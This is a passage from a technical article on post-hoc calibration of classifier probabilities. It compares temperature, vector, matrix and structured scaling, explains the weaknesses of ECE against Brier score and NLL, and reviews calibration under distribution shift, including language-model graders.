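| Histogram binning, ten bins per class | $10K$ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
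| Matrix scaling | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

The many-class version of quadratic scaling would need $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, or about a million for 100 classes, and Berta and colleagues chose not to try it.

### Overfitting by count

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its NLL on the calibration set can't be higher than temperature scaling's. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, how well matrix scaling did on new data depended on how many parameters it had to fit.

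| Dataset | Classes | Matrix parameters | Calibration examples | ECE before | ECE, matrix | ECE, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 110 | 5,000 | 4.60% | 1.00% | 0.83% |
| 20 News | 20 | 420 | 2,259 | 8.02% | 9.10% | 4.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,100 | 5,000 | 16.53% | 25.49% | 1.26% |
| Cars | 196 | 38,612 | 4,020 | 4.30% | 10.50% | 2.35% |
| Birds | 200 | 40,200 | 2,897 | 9.19% | 21.13% | 1.85% |

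The CIFAR rows are for the 110-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling had 45 examples for each parameter and worked nearly as well as temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, it had two parameters for each example and left the network much worse calibrated than no correction did. This probably happened for the same reason the network was overconfident in the first place. A calibrator with so many parameters can classify a larger share of its calibration images correctly than it would of new ones.

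Vector scaling had 25 examples per parameter on CIFAR-100 and came close to temperature scaling, with an ECE of 1.32%. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, it had 12.5 examples per parameter and did slightly worse than temperature scaling (2.23% against 1.86%).

Overfitting also reduces accuracy, because matrix scaling can change the predicted class. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, found that matrix scaling made classification significantly worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

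### Penalties that depend on the data

The alternative to removing parameters is to penalise large values of them. Dirichlet calibration uses the matrix formula on log-probabilities, with a penalty on the constants and on the off-diagonal entries of $W$, the ones that link different classes. Structured matrix scaling, from Berta and colleagues, goes further by making the penalties depend on the number of classes and examples. It first applies temperature scaling, which brings the logits of confident and unconfident networks to a similar scale, and then computes

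$$q = \text{softmax}\big((I + \text{diag}(v) + M)\,z + b\big)$$

Here $v$ adjusts each class's own multiplier, and $M$, whose diagonal is zero, links different classes. The fit minimises

$$\text{NLL} + \frac{K}{n}\lVert b \rVert^2 + \frac{K}{n}\lVert v \rVert^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\lVert M \rVert^2$$

The penalties pull the calibrator towards temperature scaling, because only the temperature remains when $v$, $M$ and $b$ are all zero. With 5,000 examples, the penalty weight on $M$ is 0.018 for 10 classes and 1.98 for 100 classes. Ten times as many examples would divide these weights by ten. Structured vector scaling is the same method without $M$.

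On CIFAR-100, calibration slightly improved test NLL with these penalties but made it much worse without them. The table gives the change for two networks, where negative numbers are improvements.

| Calibrator | ResNet-110 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.602 | −0.134 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.608 | −0.273 |
| Dirichlet calibration | +0.400 | +0.166 |
| Plain matrix scaling | +35.361 | +8.204 |

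The 10,100 parameters added almost nothing to the temperature's improvement for the ResNet but doubled it for LeNet, so LeNet's errors were not only a matter of scale. Dirichlet calibration might have done better with tuning, because it ran with a fixed default penalty and its designers recommend choosing the penalty for each dataset by cross-validation.

Structured matrix scaling doesn't seem to need its penalty strengths tuned. Berta and colleagues tuned them on half of their tabular datasets, and on the other half the tuned values did about as well as the formula above. An engineer can therefore use the whole calibration set for fitting.

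### Temperatures that vary

Another approach keeps the temperature but lets it differ between inputs. The predicted class still never changes, however many parameters determine the temperature.

In *Bin-wise Temperature Scaling (BTS)*, Ji, Jung and colleagues (2019) sort the calibration examples into up to 50 bins by confidence and fit one temperature per bin. This could correct the groups with leads of 2 and 6 exactly. Bins of equal width contain few examples at low confidence, so they also tried bins with equal numbers of examples, except that all those above 99.9% share one bin. This second version had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 11 of 12 cases. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it lowered the ECE from 5.01% to 2.97%, and adding shifted copies of the less confident calibration images lowered it to 1.74%. With any such scheme, the correction jumps at the edge of each bin, so two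 inputs with nearly equal confidence can receive noticeably different corrections.

*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) predicts a temperature for each input from the classifier's internal features. One small network measures how typical the features are of each class, and a second turns these measurements into a temperature. Both learn from the calibration set. For a single correct prediction, the NLL is lowest at a temperature near zero, and for a mistake it is usually lowest at a high one. The second network's input doesn't include whether the prediction is correct, so it learns which features tend to accompany mistakes. On CIFAR-10, it generally gave animals higher temperatures than vehicles.

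With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the method had an ECE of 2.95%, compared with 3.76% for a single temperature. It also made confidence slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a single temperature isn't designed to do. But two networks have many weights to fit on a calibration set, and the gains were often about as large as the variation between training runs.

### A comparison of nearly 2,000 cases

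Most of these results come from papers that introduced one of the methods they compared. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues compared 20 competitors, including the uncalibrated model, on most of their benchmarks. Each experiment pairs a trained model with a dataset. They fitted the calibrators on the model's validation predictions and ranked them by how much they lowered the Brier score on the test set, a quantity they call Post-Hoc Improvement. A method's win rate is the share of competitors it beats, averaged over experiments.

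| Benchmark | Experiments | Leading methods and approximate win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Older tabular models, two classes | 832 | Spline, quadratic and beta (0.6) |
| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | Spline, quadratic and beta (above 0.7) |
| Vision, two classes | 13 | Platt on log-odds (above 0.8) |
| Older tabular models, many classes | 520 | Structured matrix (0.7) |
| Newer tabular models, many classes | 84 | Spline, structured matrix and vector, about equal |
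| Vision, many classes | 20 | Structured matrix (0.95) |
| ImageNet | 8 | Ensemble temperature (almost 1.0) |

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration performed best on average over the three two-class benchmarks, followed by spline calibration. Structured matrix scaling performed best over the three many-class benchmarks other than ImageNet, followed by structured vector scaling, plain vector scaling and one-versus-rest splines. Splines beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on datasets with three classes, but lost this advantage as datasets with four, five and six classes were added to the comparison.

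The benefit of calibration varied greatly. For the older two-class tabular models, the uncalibrated model had a win rate of about 0.5, so calibration helped little. On the vision benchmarks, the uncalibrated model's win rate was below 0.2. The best average reduction in the Brier score was 0.052 for vision models with many classes but only 0.0003 for newer tabular models with many classes.

Binning methods often did worse than no calibration, especially on tabular data. The clearest failure was on ImageNet, where one-versus-rest histogram binning with equally filled bins lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points. This happened because only about one image in 1,000 belongs to any given class, while the top bin holds a tenth of the images, so the class's frequency in that bin is at most about 1%. If the network gave "goldfish" a probability of 99%, calibration lowers it to 1% or less, tied with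 dozens of other classes.

Vasilev and D'yakonov found histogram binning the best method for almost all their CIFAR-10 networks. But they compared methods by ECE on ten classes, and Berta and colleagues warn that ECE favours binning methods and doesn't measure the information they discard.

Plain matrix scaling had an only slightly better win rate than temperature scaling, and its average Brier score was worse on all three benchmarks. On vision models, it raised the score by 0.101, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.041. The two measures differ because a win rate counts a small loss and a very large one equally.

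### Is one parameter enough?

Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional" because vector scaling had learned nearly the same multiplier for every class and matrix scaling had failed. They also expected any calibrator with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small validation set, even with regularization penalties.

*CalArena* contradicts part of this. Structured matrix scaling ranked first there with the same number of parameters as plain matrix scaling, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to poor fitting. Networks do have errors that a single parameter can't correct.

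The differences between these methods are smaller than their rankings suggest. On vision models with many classes, structured matrix scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.052, and temperature scaling achieved about four-fifths of that reduction (0.041) with a single parameter. Structured matrix scaling reduced the ECE of the predicted class, the 2017 paper's measure, by 8.9 percentage points, and temperature scaling reduced it by 8.6. An engineer who uses only the network's confidence in its prediction therefore loses little by using temperature scaling. Someone who needs the probabilities of the other classes, for example to weigh the second most likely diagnosis, has more reason to use a richer method.

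The benchmark includes no language models, whose next-word predictions involve so many classes that few of these methods could run. It also omits methods that vary the temperature by input or by confidence bin. All the calibrators kept fixed settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage, and the vision results rest on only 41 experiments. The team that ran the benchmark also invented three of the leading methods (quadratic scaling and the two structured ones), although it has published its data and code so that others can check the rankings.

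### A guide by classes and data

| Classes | A few hundred examples | A few thousand | Tens of thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Platt on log-odds | Quadratic or beta | Quadratic, beta or spline |
| 3 to 20 | Temperature or structured matrix | Structured matrix | Structured matrix |
| About 100 | Temperature | Structured matrix | Structured matrix |
| About 1,000 | Temperature | Temperature | Ensemble temperature or structured vector |

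The choice of methods in the last two columns rests mostly on *CalArena*. For two classes, Berta and colleagues found that temperature, Platt and quadratic scaling performed similarly with few calibration examples, and that quadratic scaling performed better than the other two with more. In their tabular data, structured matrix scaling was best on average at every calibration-set size and number of classes.

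The boundaries between columns and the preference for temperature scaling when there are many classes and few examples are both matters of judgement. No study has mapped the boundaries. Structured matrix scaling might do as well with many classes and few examples, but 300 examples across 100 classes leave only about three per class, and temperature scaling at least cannot change which class the network predicts. Too little data also hurts temperature scaling, even though it fits only one parameter. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), temperature scaling on a CIFAR-10 network left an average ECE of 1.06% with 5,000 calibration images and 2.44% with 250.

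For calibrators without penalties, the results of Guo and colleagues suggest a rough minimum of 25 examples per parameter. This is also a judgement based on a handful of datasets. Rare classes need separate attention because vector scaling fits two parameters to each class, and a large total number of examples doesn't help a class that has only five.

With 1,000 classes, vector scaling should use log-probabilities instead of raw logits. For each input, the two differ by a constant that is the same for every class, and this constant no longer cancels in the softmax once each class has its own multiplier. On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues found that vector scaling on raw logits never improved on the uncalibrated model.

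If the table leaves more than one candidate, an engineer can split the calibration set into five parts, fit each candidate on four, measure the NLL on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. Temperature scaling is the safer choice unless the richer calibrator is clearly better.

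## Checking that the calibration worked

After fitting a calibrator, an engineer has to check whether it improves the probabilities on new inputs. A drop in the Brier score or the NLL is better evidence of improvement than the usual reliability diagram and ECE, which are both easy to misread.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against mean confidence on the horizontal axis. The engineer sorts test predictions into bins, as for the ECE, and draws one point per bin. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the earlier example of two bins, one bin lies 10 percentage points below the diagonal and the other 10 above it.

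The points on a reliability diagram don't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a histogram of the confidences should accompany them. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration error as the area between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by how often the model makes each prediction. A large gap at 40% therefore adds little to the error if the network rarely predicts with 40% confidence.

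### Why the measured ECE misleads

Chance alone moves the points off the diagonal. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, and each is right with probability 80%. The number of right answers has a standard deviation of 4, so the observed accuracy will often be 77% or 83%. The ECE uses absolute gaps, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling. For $m$ predictions with true accuracy $a$, the average gap is about

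$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi m}}$$

which is 3.2 points here. A perfectly calibrated network whose bins were all like this one would have an ECE of about 3.2%.

| Predictions per bin | Average gap under perfect calibration (accuracy 80%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points |

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect with realistic confidences in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were distributed like those of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Across a million samples of 200 predictions each, the ECE with 15 bins was systematically large.

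Binning can also hide errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 81% and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 89% and are right 81% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the gap between them is zero, although every prediction is off by 8 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also recalibrated an ImageNet network with Platt scaling and measured its error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed the true error was at least twice that.

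More bins therefore hide less error but add more noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size, but it also depends on the true calibration curve, which the engineer doesn't know. Errors in the ECE can lead the engineer to choose the wrong calibrator. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used the ECE to choose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Their choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers.

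Even a perfect measurement of calibration error would not be enough. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a useless classifier that always predicts the class frequencies can have an ECE of zero. According to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), ECE is particularly misleading when one class is much more common than the others and the model consistently gives that class a high score.

For example, a model might screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. It gives 200 patients a 50% probability of illness, and 80 of them (40%) are ill. It gives the other 800 a probability of 2%, and 20 of them (2.5%) are ill. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its illness probabilities is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 percentage points. An engineer could reduce this to zero by replacing every output with 10%, but the model would no longer identify the 200 patients at high risk.

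### Calibration error and refinement error

The Brier score and the NLL are called proper scoring rules because the true probabilities give the lowest expected score. Under any such rule, the expected score splits into the calibration error and refinement error that Berta and colleagues tracked in their work on early stopping. Let $c_k$ be the true frequency of class $k$ among all inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities $p$, and let $Y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the Brier score,

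$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (p_k - Y_k)^2\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (p_k - c_k)^2\Big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k(1-c_k)\Big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

For the NLL, the two terms inside the expectations are $\sum_k c_k \log(c_k/p_k)$ and $-\sum_k c_k \log c_k$. In the earlier worked example, temperature scaling lowered the NLL from 0.498 to 0.367. The 0.131 it removed was calibration error, and the remaining 0.367 was refinement error.

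The screening model has these scores before and after two possible corrections:

| Output | ECE | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (50% and 2%) | 2.4% | 0.139 | 0.004 | 0.135 |
| Corrected by group (40% and 2.5%) | 0 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 |

Both corrections reduce the ECE to zero, but only the first lowers the Brier score.

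A calibrator cannot reduce refinement error because its only input is the network's prediction. Two inputs with the same prediction get the same corrected prediction, so the calibrator can't separate them. Refinement error stays the same if the calibrator keeps distinct predictions distinct, as temperature scaling does, but rises if it gives the same corrected prediction to groups whose true frequencies differ, as when everyone gets 10%.

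It follows that a drop in expected loss after calibration can only come from lower calibration error. This drop, measured on $n$ test examples, is the Post-Hoc Improvement that Berta and colleagues used to rank calibrators in *CalArena*:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(p_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(g(p_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the Brier score or the NLL, and $g$ is the calibrator. One reason to prefer the Brier score is that the NLL can be infinite. For the screening model, $\Phi$ computed with the Brier score is +0.004 for the first correction and −0.041 for the second.

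The argument applies only to comparisons of one frozen network before and after correction. If two networks have different Brier scores, the one with the lower score may just be better at distinguishing the classes. The argument also fails for calibrators that use the network's internal features, such as the sample-dependent temperatures described earlier, because such calibrators can separate inputs that have the same prediction.

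ECE and Post-Hoc Improvement can rank calibration methods very differently. In the 832 experiments with older two-class tabular models, histogram binning with equally filled bins reduced ECE the most of the 20 methods, by 2.4 points on average, but had the worst average Brier score. It raised the Brier score by 0.0044 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 points. Quadratic scaling ranked first on the Brier score and thirteenth on ECE. The average changes in the Brier score are small compared with their variation between datasets.

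Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, also use the Brier score and NLL as their main measures, and treat ECE as secondary because a constant predictor can score well on it. They studied language models that grade answers, with only 24 test items per task. Even with just four bins, each would hold six items, so a perfectly calibrated grader with 80% accuracy would still show an average gap of 13 points between confidence and accuracy.

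### Smoothed and debiased estimators

An engineer may still want to know the size of the calibration error, for example to decide whether a network needs correcting. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions estimate this error with less bias than bins of equal width. Their estimator adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

Debiased estimators of calibration error subtract the gap between confidence and accuracy that chance alone would produce. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) computes this gap from a normal distribution around each bin's observed accuracy $\bar{y}$, with variance $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})/m$ for a bin of $m$ examples. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative. Without such a correction, tests based on the measured error reject well-calibrated models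 too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

Smoothed estimators replace bins with a weighted average over predictions of similar confidence. *V-ECE* instead fits a new calibrator to four-fifths of the test predictions and measures how much the calibrator improves a suitable loss on the remaining fifth, then repeats this for each fifth. An imperfect calibrator misses some of the possible improvement, so the estimate is too low on average.

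Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class classifiers. They redrew the labels from known probabilities so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same predictions overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the variants of *V-ECE* overestimated it in 13% to 34%. Computing one estimate of each kind therefore gives a rough range for the true error.

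### Calibration against human label distributions

All these measures assume that the test labels are correct, but the label for an ambiguous input is often a majority vote. If 60 of 100 people think that one sentence contradicts another and 40 disagree, the dataset records only "contradiction", and a network that predicts this label with 99% confidence seems to be right.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured how much this matters using two datasets that keep the individual votes. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each of its sentence pairs, which come from the older SNLI and MNLI datasets. Annotators judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

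Dogah fitted two temperatures for each of three image networks and three language models. The first was fitted in the usual way, by minimising NLL on validation data with single labels, and the second by minimising the Brier score against human vote shares on half of the test set. Dogah compared the two on the other half and repeated each experiment three times. Each pair in the table gives the figure for the usual temperature first, then the figure for the one fitted to vote shares.

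| Test data | Network | ECE against majority label | Brier score against vote shares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-50 | 2.0% / 2.2% | 0.139 / 0.136 | 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI (SNLI) | DistilBERT | 9.1% / 13.0% | 0.184 / 0.140 | 0.045 |
| ChaosNLI (SNLI) | BERT-base | 10.8% / 9.9% | 0.206 / 0.156 | 0.050 |
| ChaosNLI (SNLI) | BERT-large | 15.5% / 6.0% | 0.318 / 0.265 | 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI (MNLI) | DistilBERT | 24.1% / 4.1% | 0.302 / 0.169 | 0.134 |
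| ChaosNLI (MNLI) | BERT-base | 20.4% / 5.4% | 0.284 / 0.165 | 0.119 |
| ChaosNLI (MNLI) | BERT-large | 14.9% / 5.4% | 0.232 / 0.158 | 0.074 |

The usual temperature left a gap in all nine combinations of network and data, averaging 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The temperature fitted to vote shares was about 1.3 times the usual temperature for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times for language. Isotonic regression left similar gaps, so the problem is not specific to temperature scaling.

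Part of the language gap probably comes from the choice of data rather than the label type, because ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous pairs and only the second temperature was fitted on them. On the MNLI pairs, the usual temperature was also far worse against the majority labels, so a change of label type can't explain the whole gap. The clearest real conflict between the two targets is DistilBERT on the SNLI pairs, where the usual temperature was better calibrated to the majority label but worse at matching the vote shares.

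Building a validation set therefore means choosing its labels as well as its inputs. Majority labels suit a system that has to predict the recorded answer, while vote shares suit one that should warn users when people would disagree. If the individual votes are available, one randomly chosen vote per example is enough to fit a temperature to the vote shares, because it gives the same expected NLL as the full shares, though more votes reduce the noise.

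### Four checks in order

1. Test on fresh data, which played no part in training, in fitting the calibrator or in choosing between calibrators. Overfitting shows up as a large drop in NLL on the calibration set that shrinks or reverses on the test set, as with matrix scaling on CIFAR-100.

2. Compare the Brier score and NLL before and after. For each test example, subtract the loss after calibration from the loss before, then average the differences. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is the standard error. A drop smaller than about two standard errors is weak evidence of improvement, and a clear rise means that the calibrator does harm. If the Brier score falls but the NLL rises, the calibrator is probably giving some true classes a probability near zero. In *CalArena*, isotonic regression lowered the average Brier score of the older two-class tabular models by 0.002 but raised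 their NLL by 0.16. A change in accuracy after temperature scaling points to a programming error.

3. Draw the reliability diagram, with equally filled bins and error bars of two standard errors. For 100 predictions at 80% accuracy, the bars extend 8 points each way. If nearly all the points lie on the same side of the diagonal, the overall level of confidence is wrong. If they lie below it at high confidence and above it at low confidence, a single temperature is not enough. One point slightly outside its bar is no cause for concern, since about one in 20 will be there by chance.

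4. Repeat the second and third checks for each class and each important subgroup. Suppose a network is 90% confident on scans from two hospitals, and is right on 95% of the scans from one and 85% from the other. With equal numbers of scans, the combined diagram looks perfect. Failure here means gaps in opposite directions that cancel in the total.

The ECE is hard to compare across subgroups of different sizes, because noise raises it more in smaller subgroups. With ten equally filled bins and 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 10% on a subgroup of 100 people and 1% on one of 10,000. Mean confidence minus accuracy doesn't have this upward bias, so it is a fairer first comparison.

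The breakdown by class should use the probability the network gives each class. Grouping examples by their true class doesn't work, because everyone in the group "ill" is ill, so even a calibrated model would seem underconfident. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis with a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The 10% chance may matter more to the patient, but an ECE computed only on the top prediction ignores it.

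## When deployed inputs differ from the calibration set

The calibrators described so far assume that deployed inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. That stops being true when a hospital replaces its scanner, or when a classifier of insect orders receives photographs of a beetle species missing from its training data. Such inputs still belong to known classes, but accuracy on them is usually lower, and the existing calibrator may not lower confidence to match.

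### Why a fitted temperature cannot respond

Temperature scaling applies the same function to the logits of every input, so a shift in the inputs changes confidence only if it changes the logits. Blur or noise often shrinks the top logit's lead over the others, which lowers confidence a little even without refitting the temperature. The network becomes overconfident if accuracy falls further than confidence, as in the earlier example where accuracy dropped to 70% at a lead of 4. A calibration set of clean inputs can't show how far accuracy will fall.

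Calibration can also get worse when accuracy at each lead stays the same and only the mix of leads changes. In the earlier example with leads of 2 and 6 and a fitted temperature of 1.70, the network would be underconfident by 3.5 points if every deployed input had a lead of 2.

A more flexible formula doesn't help if the calibration data give it nothing to work with. In 2020, Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, let the temperature rise with a score for how unusual each input is:

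$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \cdot \text{novelty}(x)$$

When they chose both numbers on ordinary validation data, $T_1$ was usually zero, because those data contained too few unusual inputs to show that a higher temperature would help. They then added examples from the shifted test distribution to the validation data, which they call cheating. On gender classification of faces, where the shifted examples were people under 18 or over 59, the new formula gave an NLL of 0.297, compared with 0.328 for a single temperature fitted on the same mixed data.

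Unlabelled deployed inputs are not enough, in general, to correct a model's confidence. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two situations in which all deployed inputs are identical. The prediction is right 25% of the time in one and 75% of the time in the other. A procedure that uses labelled calibration data and unlabelled deployed inputs receives the same data in both situations, so it must give the same confidence, which will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Every remedy therefore needs either new labels or an assumption about the shift.

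### Evidence from images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the problem widely known in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE when the corruption was weak. The ECE rose significantly as the corruption got stronger, but temperature scaling still did much better than no correction. Averaging the predictions of ten networks did even better under strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the gain.

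In a more recent study of satellite and aerial images, temperature scaling left the ECE under shift almost unchanged, although it lowered the NLL under cloud. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset and added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The table shows the average ECE over four datasets at the third of five cloud strengths, where mean accuracy fell from 84% to 34%.

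| Encoders pretrained on | ECE, clean, no correction | ECE under cloud, no correction | ECE under cloud, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 3.4% | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary photographs | 3.8% | 24.1% | 25.1% |

The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images also barely predicted their ranking under this level of cloud (correlation 0.07), so clean-image results were no guide to choosing an encoder. Users could not avoid the errors by rejecting uncertain predictions either, because the accuracy gained by discarding the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to about zero as the corruptions got stronger.

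A shift can also change what an image shows without degrading it. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to name broad categories using only some of the subtypes in each, then tested them on the others. In a dataset based on ImageNet, the networks learned 25 categories from 383 subtypes and were tested on 3,872 new ones. In another, from the nature-photography collection iNaturalist, the categories were 25 orders of living things and the subtypes were species.

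A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7% on the new ImageNet subtypes, but its confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Su and colleagues fitted two calibrators on held-out images of the subtypes used in training. Each cell gives the ECE with no correction, with temperature scaling and with vector scaling.

| Dataset | Subtypes used in training | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 2.5% / 1.4% / 1.0% | 21.7% / 17.8% / 16.6% |
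| Living-17 | 4.5% / 2.2% / 3.7% | 27.6% / 19.6% / 25.3% |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4% / 1.6% / 3.4% | 26.5% / 18.7% / 25.0% |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 10.3% / 1.4% / 4.8% | 19.3% / 8.3% / 12.5% |

The ECE on familiar subtypes was 1.4% for both the first and last datasets, but on new subtypes it was 17.8% and 8.3% respectively, so an engineer who checked only familiar subtypes would underestimate the error. Vector scaling did worse than temperature scaling on the new subtypes of three datasets, and Su and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the familiar subtypes. It also did worse on fresh images of the familiar subtypes in those three datasets, so its poor results on them may be mostly due to ordinary overfitting rather than a special weakness under shift.

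A temperature fitted on clean data seems to correct the overconfidence a network had before the shift but not what the shift adds, so it helps more when the network was already very overconfident. The iNaturalist network needed a temperature of 1.65 on familiar subtypes, and this reduced its ECE on new ones by 57%. The ImageNet network needed only 1.2, and the reduction was 18%. The satellite classifiers were nearly calibrated on clean images, so their temperatures were presumably close to 1 and had little effect on the ECE.

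New subtypes cause more overconfidence than corrupted images that reduce accuracy by the same amount. Su and colleagues corrupted images of familiar subtypes until a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on new subtypes. Its confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images but only 9.9 points on the new subtypes. Confidence also became worse at separating right from wrong predictions on new subtypes, with AUROC 15 to 18 points lower on most of the datasets. Rescaling can't fix this because it hardly changes how predictions rank by confidence.

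Among the 25 ImageNet categories, predictions on new subtypes were most overconfident for categories with few training subtypes, while those for "dog", which had 117, stayed calibrated. When Su and colleagues kept the number of images per category fixed and raised the number of subtypes from one to four, the gap in ECE between familiar and new subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points.

### Language models on a new task

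An engineer may also calibrate a language model that grades answers, often called a judge, on one task and use it on another. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges on eight tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. They fitted each correction on 24 items from one task and tested it on 24 items from another, for 1,176 combinations in all.

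The table covers the main 448 combinations, with eight small judges. The Brier score here uses only the probability that the answer is correct, so it runs from 0 to 1. Without correction it averaged 0.414.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
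| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 items from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 items from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Calibrating with 16 labels from the deployed task worked better than calibrating with 24 from a different task. The advantage over temperature scaling fitted on another task was small compared with the uncertainty. The advantage over Platt scaling fitted on another task was larger, and it appeared again when a different model wrote the answers. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its constant encodes how often answers were correct in the first task. In a fifth of the fits, its slope was almost zero, so it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to the first task's average accuracy.

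Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The uncorrected judges scored much worse, and temperature scaling with a temperature from another task improved their score only to 0.267. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from pushing extreme probabilities towards 50%, which would help such overconfident judges on almost any task.

Reusing Platt scaling from another task helped better judges less and was more likely to harm them. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the uncorrected score was 0.299. Platt scaling from another task raised it by 0.018 and did harm in 55% of cases, while Platt scaling on 16 items from the new task lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, showed the same pattern, with a rise of 0.052 and a fall of 0.052 respectively, though one model is weak evidence.

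Afrin and Shihab show that comparing accuracy on the two tasks can fail to reveal a calibration problem. Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 25% and 75% equally often. On one task these are exactly right, and on another they are reversed, so that answers scored at 25% are correct 75% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error is zero on the first and 50 points on the second. In their data, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was only 0.25, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the new task, and the engineer could use those labels to fit a temperature.

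### Reweighting the calibration set

Importance weighting makes the calibration set resemble the deployed inputs by giving some examples more weight than others. Let $p_s(x)$ be the density of inputs in the calibration set (the source) and $p_t(x)$ their density in use (the target). The engineer multiplies the loss $\ell$ of each calibration example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

and fits the temperature to the weighted average. This works because the source density cancels:

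$$\mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)] = \int p_s(x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_t[\ell(x,y)]$$

The derivation assumes that the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, is the same in deployment as in the calibration set. It also assumes that every kind of input that occurs in deployment occurs in the calibration set. If one is missing, $p_s(x)$ is zero where $p_t(x)$ is not, and there is no example to give more weight to.

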